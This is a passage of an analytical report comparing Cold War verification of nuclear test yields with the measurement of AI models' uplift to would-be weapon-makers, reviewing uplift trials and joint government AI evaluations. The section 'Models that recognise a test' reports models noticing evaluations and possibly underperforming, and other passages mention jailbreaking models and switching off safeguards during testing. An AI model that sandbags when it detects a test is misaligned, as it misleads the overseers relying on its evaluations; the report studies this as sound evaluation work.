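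Both accounts can be largely true, because one is about why some officials in Washington favoured the experiment and the other is about what it did for the people who carried it out.

### The seismologists who went first

American scientists had set up instruments near the Soviet test site two years before the joint experiment, without their government's help. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), wanted private scientists to place seismic stations around both countries' test sites. In January 1986 he drafted identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev. Cochran recalled in the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026) that a Soviet diplomat insisted the letters also call for the United States to join the moratorium on nuclear testing, which ended the plan to send them.

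Cochran reached Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, through other American scientists. Velikhov held a workshop in Moscow that May. Cochran presented his plan on 22 May, and the NRDC and the academy signed an agreement six days later. Cochran said in 1987 that Velikhov had obtained government approval for the basic idea. In 2026 Cochran said Velikhov never got all the permissions he needed.

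The American team arrived in Moscow in early July with 20 tons of equipment and learned that it could not travel to the test site area. Cochran got his team in by signing a memorandum stating that the project did not need to record nuclear tests. By the end of August the team had three stations about 200 kilometres from the site. When Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, a military official flew to each station before every test and had the instruments sealed. Getting the team back afterwards was slow, and in the first weeks the stations were offline about half the time. But the NRDC now received official advance notice of Soviet tests, which no outsider had received before.

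The stations could help measure the site bias even without recording a Soviet explosion. A P wave loses the same share of its strength travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as in the opposite direction. Seismologists could therefore record American tests at the Kazakh stations and compare the magnitudes with those from well-calibrated stations elsewhere. A higher magnitude in Kazakhstan would mean the rock there absorbed less of the wave, and it would absorb equally little of a wave leaving a Soviet test. Cochran reported in April 1987 that the preliminary results were consistent with Soviet compliance.

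The Reagan administration made the American half of the project difficult. It would let the visiting Soviet seismologists see the proposed station sites only if they first watched a nuclear explosion and a CORRTEX demonstration at the Nevada Test Site. They refused, so their visas allowed them only seven days in the country. Working in La Jolla, California, the two teams chose the Nevada sites from slides, rock samples and maps. Cochran pointed out that the seismologists had no expertise in CORRTEX, and accused the administration of using them for propaganda.

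The unofficial project grew into a permanent seismic network. In April 1988, IRIS (a consortium of American universities) and the US Geological Survey agreed with the Soviet Academy to install stations across the Soviet Union. Eleven were operating by 1993 and workers were installing seven more, according to van der Vink and Paine. (Van der Vink worked for IRIS, so he had an interest in presenting the network as important.) Unlike CORRTEX, such a network can help detect unannounced explosions.

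### The experiment, the data exchange and the thaw

Improved relations under Gorbachev deserve the most credit. Moscow admitted the NRDC's seismologists in 1986, two years before the experiment, and this new openness probably made the experiment possible. The on-site measurements planned under the 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions had gone unused for more than a decade.

The exchange of data should have mattered more than the explosion at Shagan for revising estimates of Soviet yields. If seismic estimates have a random uncertainty factor of 1.3, calibrating a site with one explosion of known yield gives a combined factor of about 1.45. Five explosions lower it to 1.33, and a sixth leaves it at 1.33 after rounding. By this arithmetic, the five yields Moscow declared could have provided nearly all the precision. The joint explosion gave Americans a reason to believe the declared yields, because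 they had measured its yield themselves.

The experiment mattered for ratification mainly because the United States had made on-site measurement a condition, and the Soviet Union doubted that such measurement could work without exposing secrets. Trying it at both sites eased much of that doubt. An administration willing to rely on calibrated seismology could have sought ratification in 1988 using the declared yields alone, but senators who suspected Moscow of cheating might well have distrusted those yields too.

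## Can the help an AI model gives a weapon-maker be measured as yield can?

With enough volunteers, evaluators can measure a model's uplift (how much it helps people do a task) with about as little random error as seismologists had when they estimated yields in the 1980s. Bias is a harder problem because an explosion has one yield, while a model's uplift varies with the person, the task and how skilfully the person uses the model. Nobody has a true value to check the estimates against, and developers can release several new models before a single trial ends.

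### How evaluators estimate uplift

Evaluators running a controlled trial cannot let volunteers build a weapon. They can instead assign a proxy task, such as producing a harmless virus. They can also have experts grade the volunteers' written plans, but this doesn't test whether the plans would work.

The Virology Capabilities Test, one of the question sets used as a quicker substitute, asks about problems that come up in laboratory work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of virologists on such questions, even in their own specialities. The test measures how much the model knows, but a beginner may be able to use only part of that knowledge.

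In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get the model to help them plan an attack and then rate its help. Anthropic uses a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 means the model was no more useful than textbooks or a simple web search, 2 means it saved the expert meaningful time, and 4 means it offered insights that few experts could. This method has no comparison group, so each expert has to imagine how the work would have gone without the model.

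Cyberattacks are easier to test safely, because an evaluator can build an isolated computer network with known weaknesses and hide a string of text in it. The attacker can be a person or an AI agent that can run programs by itself. Producing the string proves that the attack worked, so the test needs no expert graders. Security researchers call this a capture-the-flag challenge.

Question sets and automated challenges measure what a model can do alone, so evaluators have to infer how much a person would gain from using it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label for trials with people, because the word implies that the model helps and because different research communities use it for different questions.

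### Difference or ratio

Let p₁ be the share of people who succeed with the model and p₀ the share who succeed without it. Evaluators can express uplift in two ways:

difference = p₁ − p₀

ratio = p₁ / p₀

Suppose a model raises the success rate of beginners from 2 to 6 percent and that of trained chemists from 40 to 60 percent. The chemists gain more in percentage points, 20 compared with 4, but the beginners gain more in proportion, since their rate triples while the chemists' rises by half. To estimate how many more attacks might succeed, a government needs the difference in percentage points and the number of people in each group who would try. If 1,000 beginners and 50 chemists tried, the model would add 40 successful beginners and 10 successful chemists.

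These measures are easy to confuse, as a real trial shows. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices solved biology problems on a computer, with or without AI models. The models raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, a difference of about 12 percentage points and a ratio of about 3.4. The paper's headline figure is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures), which is always further from 1 than the ratio of success rates. Two governments could quote different figures from the same trial and seem to disagree about the result.

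### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that 25 percent of people succeed without a model and evaluators want to be able to detect a rise to 40 percent. By convention they accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the model makes no difference. They also want 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

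n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

= 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.24) / 0.0225 ≈ 149,

or about 150 per group and 300 in all. (The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two chances.) Smaller effects need far more people, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a rise from 25 to 32.5 percent takes about 570 people per group. With only ten per group, the success rate would have to rise from 25 to nearly 80 percent.

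Even a trial with 300 people gives a fairly rough answer. If 25 percent succeed without the model and 40 percent with it, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 5 to 25 percentage points. The ratio of the success rates is 1.6, with an uncertainty factor of about 1.4. This random error is similar to the factor of 1.45 that seismologists had when estimating yields from P waves in Nevada, but it matters more here because the interval for the ratio reaches down to 1.1, which is almost no uplift.

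If two unbiased teams each ran a trial of this size on the same model, their estimates of the difference could be as much as 15 points apart by chance alone, so a smaller bias would be hard to detect by comparing two teams' results.

### What the trials of 2025 and 2026 found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public laboratory trial, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The trial randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups. Both could use the internet, and one could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results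 did not know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with models finished the three core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval of 0.24 to 2.62. That is an uncertainty factor of about 3.3, far worse than the factor of two that the Reagan administration found unacceptable in seismology. The same result looks more precise when expressed as a difference, with an interval from roughly 9 percentage points worse with models to 6 points better.

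The investigators had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. With the actual rates, they calculated that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a model that doubled the odds of success. There was some sign that the models helped in the task of growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. After seeing how few people had finished, the investigators combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which gave a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but it cannot distinguish a useless model from a moderately useful one.

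The cause of the failures is also in dispute. On one core task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that the obstacle was hands-on skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, rechecked the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. By that count, up to 41 percent succeeded at the hands-on step, rather than 21 percent. Many of the others had failed before hands-on skill mattered, partly because the models gave them bad advice. The models of 2026 no longer made several of those mistakes. As with the time window for the Piledriver explosion, the conclusion depended on what the analysts chose to count.

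Zhang and colleagues had found a large effect with models from the same period, but their novices worked entirely on a computer. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 28 percent, novices without them scored 5 percent, and experts who used only the internet scored 22 percent. The two trials are compatible because they measured uplift on different tasks.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which Amazon ran with 527 non-experts, most of whom had taken at least one relevant course. Participants wrote attack plans with an unreleased model, with the internet alone, or with the internet first and the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which of these methods had been used. To count as "material", an improvement had to be statistically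 significant and equal at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. Only radiological weapon plans met this standard. Chemical, biological and nuclear plans did not, but each domain had only about 45 people per group, so the trial could have missed smaller effects. In at least one domain, the effects on new and revised plans were statistically significant but in opposite directions.

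The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned a randomised trial on cyberattacks from the research organisation RAND. From September 2025 to January 2026, 157 people, half of them with AI models, tried to complete three chains of hacking challenges. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that the uplift in completing whole chains was generally not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without a model.

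Developers also report trials in their system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models, but these trials are usually small. In April 2026 Anthropic described one in which PhD-level biologists had 16 hours to write a virology protocol, and graders checked each protocol for 18 critical errors. The 12 biologists who used Claude Mythos Preview made 4.3 errors on average, significantly fewer than the six-person control group. The ten who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Users of Opus 4.5, an even older model, averaged 5.6, but they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. With groups this small, the extra day, chance or a real difference between the models could each explain the gap between the two Opus groups.

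Two other trials were too small to give statistically significant results. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, with beginners who used OpenAI's o1 model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared the developer's new model, Beam, with an existing Chinese one, Kimi K3.

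### One model, many uplifts

The teams of 1988 tried to measure a single number, the explosion's yield, and the host had its own figure for it from radiochemistry. An AI developer has no equivalent figure for how much its model helps a beginner. It knows how it trained the model, but it has to run the same kind of trial as everyone else to measure that help. Researchers cannot yet determine it by examining the model's internal workings either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that the methods for doing this are not mature enough to produce evidence that all AI experts would accept.

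Uplift has a true value once evaluators fix the model, the task, the tools, the time allowed and the population from which they draw volunteers. It is the difference between the average success rates with and without the model, and evaluators could estimate it to any precision with a large enough trial. But changing any of those conditions gives a different true value. In the RAND trial, the same models appeared to help novices more than three times as much as technical users.

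Elicitation makes a large difference to measured uplift. On a set of questions about molecular biology, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models scored 25 percent, while the best model working alone scored 49 percent. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the people with models never uploaded an image, even though a photograph can help a model identify what has gone wrong with an experiment. All of them had received four hours of training in using AI. A team that trained its volunteers for a week might have measured a larger uplift from the same models.

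Safeguards also affect the result. Half of the RAND participants with AI access had a model refuse to answer, and 40 percent of those needed three or more further attempts. That trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards, which is closer to what an ordinary user would experience. The laboratory trial removed the safety filters, so its result is closer to what an attacker could do after getting past them. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, an attacker can also try to remove its safeguards altogether.

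Evaluators also have to decide what "without the model" means. Most trials compare a model with the internet. Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3 because it wanted to know how much risk its release would add. By that standard, a very capable model has little uplift if an equally capable one is already available, even if both would help a beginner a great deal.

Experts who judge the same model can disagree widely. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that two chemistry experts had rated Claude Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, a 3 on its scale, while a third had rated it 0. Readings from individual seismic stations also differed a good deal until seismologists worked out each station's bias and corrected for it. Evaluators could correct for each expert's bias in a similar way by having every expert rate the same series of models, but three experts would be too few.

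Even an automated test's results can depend on its settings. Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test to let newer models spend more effort on reasoning, and the ranking of two models reversed. Claude Opus 5 led Claude Mythos 5 by 59 percent to 56 on the old version but trailed it by 55 to 59 on the new one. Anthropic reasonably does not consider these differences meaningful, but a government looking for evidence that a rival's model was ahead could choose the version that favored that model.

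### How long a calibration lasts

Results about AI models go out of date much sooner than yield data from Shagan River, where the rock hardly changed between the first Soviet test and the last. When Soviet scientists published the yields of explosions from 1972, Sykes could still use them to check a formula for the site, though the explosions were 17 years old.

RAND's cyber trial ended in January 2026. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that anyone could install. Using models available in April, it solved each challenge in less than an hour, for under $20 in total, with simple instructions that required no knowledge of hacking. Participants in the trial had worked for up to eight hours with 2025 chatbots and almost never finished the harder challenges. When RAND published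 the trial's results on 28 May, they were already out of date as a measure of what a novice could do.

The laboratory trial had a similar problem while it was running. According to METR, developers launched four new frontier models during those eight weeks. Two of them became available to the participants partway through, so the set of models being tested changed during the trial. Developers also change a model in response to test results. After the radiological result, Amazon retrained its model and updated its content filters, so it never released the version whose uplift it had measured. The new version no longer exceeded the threshold.

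Two AI teams that tested one model together might be able to apply what they learned to later models. In 1988 the Americans were calibrating their methods for a test site, and they could apply the correction to later explosions there, even of completely different weapons. Similarly, if one AI team consistently got less out of models than the other, or recruited less capable volunteers, the gap might persist when both moved on to a new model. But elicitation methods change, and a team that was good at prompting chatbots in 2025 would not necessarily be good at running agents in 2026. The two teams would need to repeat the comparison whenever the technology changed this much.

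### Models that recognise a test

A model's behaviour can depend on whether its input looks like a test, whereas a bomb does not react to the measuring cable buried beside it. Since 2025 developers and outside evaluators have reported models writing in their reasoning that a task is probably an evaluation, and in some experiments this changed how they behaved. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* listed among its limitations that such awareness might be more common than the company believed.

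It is hard to tell how much this affects measurements of uplift. When Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 that it had trained to answer harmful requests, the model still occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks. Leftover safety training could have caused this, rather than the model recognizing a test. Anthropic thinks the effect was too small to change its conclusions.

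If a model does perform below its ability when it detects a test, comparing two teams' results may not reveal it. Both teams would underestimate the model, and their agreement would make the low estimate look correct. The two CORRTEX cables at Kearsarge had the same weakness, since unusual rock would have affected both readings equally. Trials in which people use the model may be less vulnerable, because weeks of questions from beginners look more like normal use than a list of exam questions does.

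### Yield also depended on agreed conditions

Yield was harder to measure than the contrast with AI suggests. The Los Alamos formula was fitted to past explosions, analysts chose the time window from experience, and the host had to accept limits on how it arranged the test. American and Soviet negotiators made yield measurable partly by agreeing on such conditions.

AI evaluators can do the same, and some already have. Gupta and colleagues defined a non-expert by setting a maximum amount of relevant coursework for each type of weapon and, except for nuclear weapons, a minimum. They also specified the scenario and the attacker's budget, and decided in advance how large an improvement would count. Some of their supporting thresholds came from discussions with experts and could reasonably have been different, but that is not a serious problem if both sides accept the same thresholds before seeing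 any results.

Calibration requires only an agreed reference. Two teams that test the same model under the same conditions can learn how much their methods' results differ without knowing how much the model would actually help a weapon-maker. Each government could then account for that difference when reading the other side's reports.

However, two teams can agree closely and both be wrong, and AI has no counterpart to radiochemistry that would expose the error. This may be tolerable for comparing reports. It would be much more serious for a treaty that set a maximum uplift, as the TTBT set a maximum yield, because the two countries would then need to know whether a model was actually above or below the limit.

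### The AI tests closest to yield

Automated cyber challenges resemble a yield measurement most closely. An agent passes by producing a hidden text, so scoring needs no expert judgement. Two teams can run identical copies of a challenge hundreds of times, until the random error is negligible. The main drawback is that the challenges stop being informative once models can solve them all, as happened with RAND's. Sperisen and colleagues also note that nobody defended the target networks, and they recommend adding active defenders. This would make the tests more realistic but also make the results depend on the defenders' skill.

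Some biology tests have a reference value that the evaluator can keep secret. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one that OpenAI calls Bio-Probe. Seven academics supplied the results of 21 experiments they had run but not yet made public. The model reads about each experiment and estimates the probability that the result supports a given hypothesis. The academics know the right answers, much as the host of a nuclear test knew its yield, and the model cannot have seen those answers during training. Twenty-one experiments is a small number, but more laboratories could contribute.

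Laboratory trials with harmless proxy tasks are harder to repeat, but their outcomes are still objective because researchers can use instruments to check whether cells are alive or a virus is present. Grading attack plans is less like measuring yield because no experiment can check the grades. Expert red-teaming is the least like measuring yield because it relies on the experts' opinions and has no comparison group.

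The tests most like yield measurements are the least informative about uplift, because they don't involve human participants. A laboratory trial comes closer to measuring what governments want to know, but the one in Cambridge took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. METR proposes running such trials about every six months and using them to validate the question sets that evaluators can give to every new model. Lamb had suggested using CORRTEX in a similar way, taking a few on-site measurements to calibrate the seismic method.

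Seismologists could derive the relation between magnitude and yield because they had data from dozens of explosions. To find a comparable relation between a model's test scores and how much it helps a weapon-maker, evaluators would need a series of trials that gave similar volunteers the same task but models of different ability. The trials published so far differ too much from one another to establish such a relation.

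## What joint AI testing have governments done so far?

Governments have tested AI models together since 2024, but only with friendly partners. US government evaluators and a state-backed Chinese laboratory have each tested the other country's models, but separately. The tests among partners are still informative for rivals because they show how much two honest teams' results can differ when they test the same model.

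### The first joint tests

In November 2024 the American and British governments' AI safety institutes (AISIs) published the first results from joint testing of an AI model. Both had tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), they ran "separate but complementary tests" in areas including biology, cyberattacks and software. They published a similar evaluation of OpenAI's o1 that December. Dividing the work covers more risks, but it shows little about how the two institutes' methods differ, because comparing methods requires a score from each institute on the same test.

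The International Network of AI Safety Institutes produced such scores in a pilot exercise the same month. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), they chose easy public tests because they wanted to learn about the process more than the model.

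On a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 96.4 percent in the US institute's test, 94.8 percent in the British test and 89.9 percent in Singapore's. The Americans and British put their random error at about half a percentage point, so chance was unlikely to explain Singapore's result. The three teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to limits on the length of the model's output and to the way the software extracted the model's final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 percent.

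The second test measured reading comprehension, with a score that combines how much of the model's answer is right and how much of the right answer it includes. The US institute got 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and Britain 73.3. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining their instructions, while the other two gave it basic ones. The gap of more than nine points between the American and British scores therefore came mostly from differences in prompting, and nobody had made a mistake this time. Neither score is wrong, since the right amount of effort depends on whether the evaluator wants to know what a model can do at its best or what an ordinary user would get.

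If the teams had compared only final scores, they could have spent months without finding the fault in the mathematics test.

### The network's exercises of 2025

The United States did not take part in the network's next two exercises. In the first, nine other members tested whether two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, would refuse harmful requests in ten languages. Another AI model graded the answers before human speakers of each language checked them (Vij, Chua and colleagues 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The humans disagreed with the AI grader on 18.9 percent of the answers in Japanese and 10.6 percent in Mandarin, but no more than 5 percent in English. In the most common kind of disagreement, the grader had accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave the harmful help. If American and Chinese evaluators shared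 an automated grader like this one, it could be biased by different amounts in English and Mandarin.

Some disagreements were about what counts as harm. One request tested whether the models would help infringe the copyright of a poem by T.S. Eliot. The Canadian evaluators pointed out that this copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping was legal there.

The network's third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents. Its cyberattack tests are the most relevant here because, of all AI tests, they most resemble a yield measurement. Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office tested two open-weight models on 40 professional-level hacking challenges from Cybench and 79 easier ones from Intercode. They first agreed on common settings, which gave each model ten attempts at every challenge and up to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. Each team then varied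 different settings to see what changed.

Most of the changes made little difference. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), rewording the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect on success, and doubling the token limit barely helped. The choice of challenges mattered far more, with the models solving roughly 8 to 11 percent of Cybench and 57 to 68 percent of Intercode. One model also did worse when the evaluators raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. (The full report identifies this as Model E, but UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, identifies it as Model F. Somebody seems to have swapped the labels.)

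These results reflect differences in settings more than differences between the institutes, because the teams had agreed on a common starting point and divided the variations among themselves. The exercise also uncovered faults in the tests. The instructions for one Intercode challenge referred to encrypt.py as encrypt.txt, and this error directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13 percent of one model's failures and 40 percent of the other's. Many of those challenges could still be solved another way, so the faults do not explain all the failures. But if two countries used the same faulty copy of a test, both would get scores that were too low, and the match between their scores would hide the problem.

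The network changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time it completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers how to make evaluations comparable and how to elicit a model's abilities, the two problems that had divided the three institutes in the pilot.

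### One set of tasks, two laboratories

The closest thing to the 1988 experiment so far is a test that South Korea and Singapore finished in January 2026. The two countries' institutes gave the same three models the same 11 office tasks, such as handling a refund request, and checked whether the agents leaked private data. Each institute ran every task ten times per model on its own system. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) write in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* that the institutes had agreed on the main features of the set-up and the marking criteria. They built their systems independently to find out whether doing so would change the results.

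It changed them a great deal, as the figures in Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) show:

| Measure | Model | Singapore | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs fully correct and fully safe | A | 39.4% | 8.2% |
| | B | 13.6% | 2.9% |
| | C | 2.1% | 0% |
| Runs fully safe | A | 56.9% | 34.5% |
| | B | 35.5% | 13.5% |
| | C | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| Safety conditions met | A | 84.1% | 79.4% |
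| | B | 69.5% | 59.5% |
| | C | 63.5% | 59.6% |

With about 110 runs of each model per institute, a gap of 31 percentage points for Model A is far too large to be due to chance. Singapore AISI attributes it to differences in the set-up and in the scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools. One known difference was in how the agents communicated with the user, who was played by another AI model. Singapore's software alternated turns between the agent and the user, while in Korea's system the agent had to choose to contact the user. This may have affected how quickly the agents used up their permitted turns. Korea cut off 41 of Model C's 110 runs at the limit, while Singapore cut off 13.

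The size of the gap also depends heavily on the measure. The institutes' results for Model A were within five percentage points of each other on the share of safety conditions met. But a run counts as fully correct and safe only if it meets every condition, which magnifies small differences. Model A met 85 percent of the correctness conditions in Singapore and 73 percent in Korea. If a task had ten conditions and the agent met each one independently at those rates, 20 percent of runs would be perfect in Singapore and 4 percent in Korea. Real conditions are not independent, but the example shows how two governments could describe the same pair of tests as close agreement or as a fivefold difference.

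Both institutes ranked the models in the same order on nearly every measure, so their results are more reliable for comparing models than for measuring how safe any of them is. Seismologists calculated a correction for the bias between test sites, but a similar correction between the institutes might not carry over from one model to another. Singapore's rate of fully safe runs was 1.6 times Korea's for Model A, 2.6 times for Model B and about 5 times for Model C. A correction based on Model A alone would have left most of the gap on Model C unexplained, although the numbers are small enough that chance could account for some of this variation.

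### American tests of Chinese models

The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. A month later President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate advanced Chinese models and publish the results. Its first major report, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

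CAISI has since tested several newer Chinese models. It judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

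Figures like the eight months come from a combined score. CAISI uses an approach inspired by item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. In its cyber assessments, a lead of D points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by

10^(D/400).

If one model solves half of a set of tasks, a model scoring 400 points lower has a tenth of the odds and solves about 9 percent. One scoring 100 points lower solves about 36 percent. The method lets CAISI compare models that took partly different tests, but the score's reliability depends on the quality of those tests.

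Evaluators had only limited access in July 2026, when CAISI and the UK AISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 a week after its release. Moonshot had not yet published the model's parameters, and the way it hosted the model limited which tests they could run. They based its overall cyber score on a single set of 41 tasks, so the score had a wider margin of error than those of other models. CAISI (2026) also describes a simulated attack on a company's network that takes an expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from Z.ai. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models finished it in six and seven. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate from well under 1 percent to about 45 percent, so the average number of steps is the more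 useful figure.

The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. They didn't need to do this with Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

CAISI's tests resemble the American estimates of Soviet yields in that one government measures the other's products by its own methods and publishes the conclusion. As with the yield estimates, politics has also played a part. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the DeepSeek report as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. But when a model is open-weight, CAISI's evaluators have an advantage over the seismologists, because they have the model itself and can run it as often as they like. Chinese scientists can also run the same tests to check the results.

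The remaining source of bias is elicitation. An American team with more experience of American models could easily get weaker performance from a Chinese one, which would exaggerate the American lead. The 2024 pilot showed that refining the instructions can raise a score by several points, even in tests among friendly governments. There is no evidence that CAISI's results have this bias, but its own tests cannot rule it out. The seismic bias had the opposite effect, making Soviet explosions look larger than they were. A government that underestimates a rival's model may be badly prepared for an attack that uses it.

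CAISI's announcements on DeepSeek and Kimi K3 include no response from the developers. Cai Cuihong, an expert on AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, raised a more general objection in May 2026. She favoured exchanging methods for evaluating models, but said China would not passively accept frameworks for assessing risk "defined unilaterally by the US". The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, which quotes her and several other Chinese scholars, says their views are not official policy.

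### Chinese tests of extreme risks

The main Chinese counterpart to CAISI's work comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and deception. Crossing a "yellow line" is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards, and crossing a "red line" means developers should suspend work on the model or withdraw it. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks.

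The February 2026 update covered eight Chinese and five American models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, used Cybench as a proxy for how much a model would help a human attacker. The models solved easy and moderately difficult challenges quickly but consistently failed those that required long planning. They usually succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they were poor at finding and fixing their own mistakes. This conclusion was out of date by July, when Kimi K3 had completed all 32 steps of the simulated attack once and American models were doing so more often than not. The update included no new tests of biological or chemical risks.

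*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the laboratory's results resembled what his company had found. Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI, that the findings of the Shanghai study, which covered about 20 models, "rhyme with those that come out of Western labs".

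His remark is good evidence that scientists in both countries worry about the same risks and test for them in similar ways, but weak evidence that their measurements agree. Two laboratories could both conclude that current models are below the highest danger level even if their underlying scores were far apart, just as two seismologists could agree that an explosion was below 300 kt but disagree about whether it was below 150 kt.

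### Has anyone compared the two countries' scores?

A proper comparison needs both countries' results for the same model on the same test, with settings similar enough to interpret. There does not appear to be a published pair of results like this. The Chinese models that CAISI has evaluated and those in the Shanghai laboratory's latest report come partly from the same developers, but the versions differ:

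| Developer | Tested by CAISI | In the Shanghai report of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1, R1-0528, V3.1, V4 Pro | None |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking, Kimi K3 | Kimi K2 Instruct 0905 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | GLM-5.2 | GLM-4.7 |

A difference between CAISI's score for Kimi K2 Thinking and the Shanghai score for an earlier Kimi K2 could reflect improvement in the model, differences between the testers, or both. Comparing the two scores would be like comparing an American reading of one explosion with a Soviet reading of another. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 used the developer's reported results as well as its own tests, but the developer is not a second government and has an interest in a high score.

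The missing comparison would take few resources. Evaluators in both countries already know Cybench, since the Shanghai laboratory has used it and CAISI wrote the version that the international network used in 2025. Suppose each country ran the same open-weight model ten times on each of the 40 challenges, and the model's true success rate was 20 percent. If their methods were equivalent, the two scores would usually be within about 5.5 percentage points of each other. With 100 attempts per challenge, they would usually be within 2 points. A gap as large as the one between the American and British reading scores would then clearly indicate a systematic difference.

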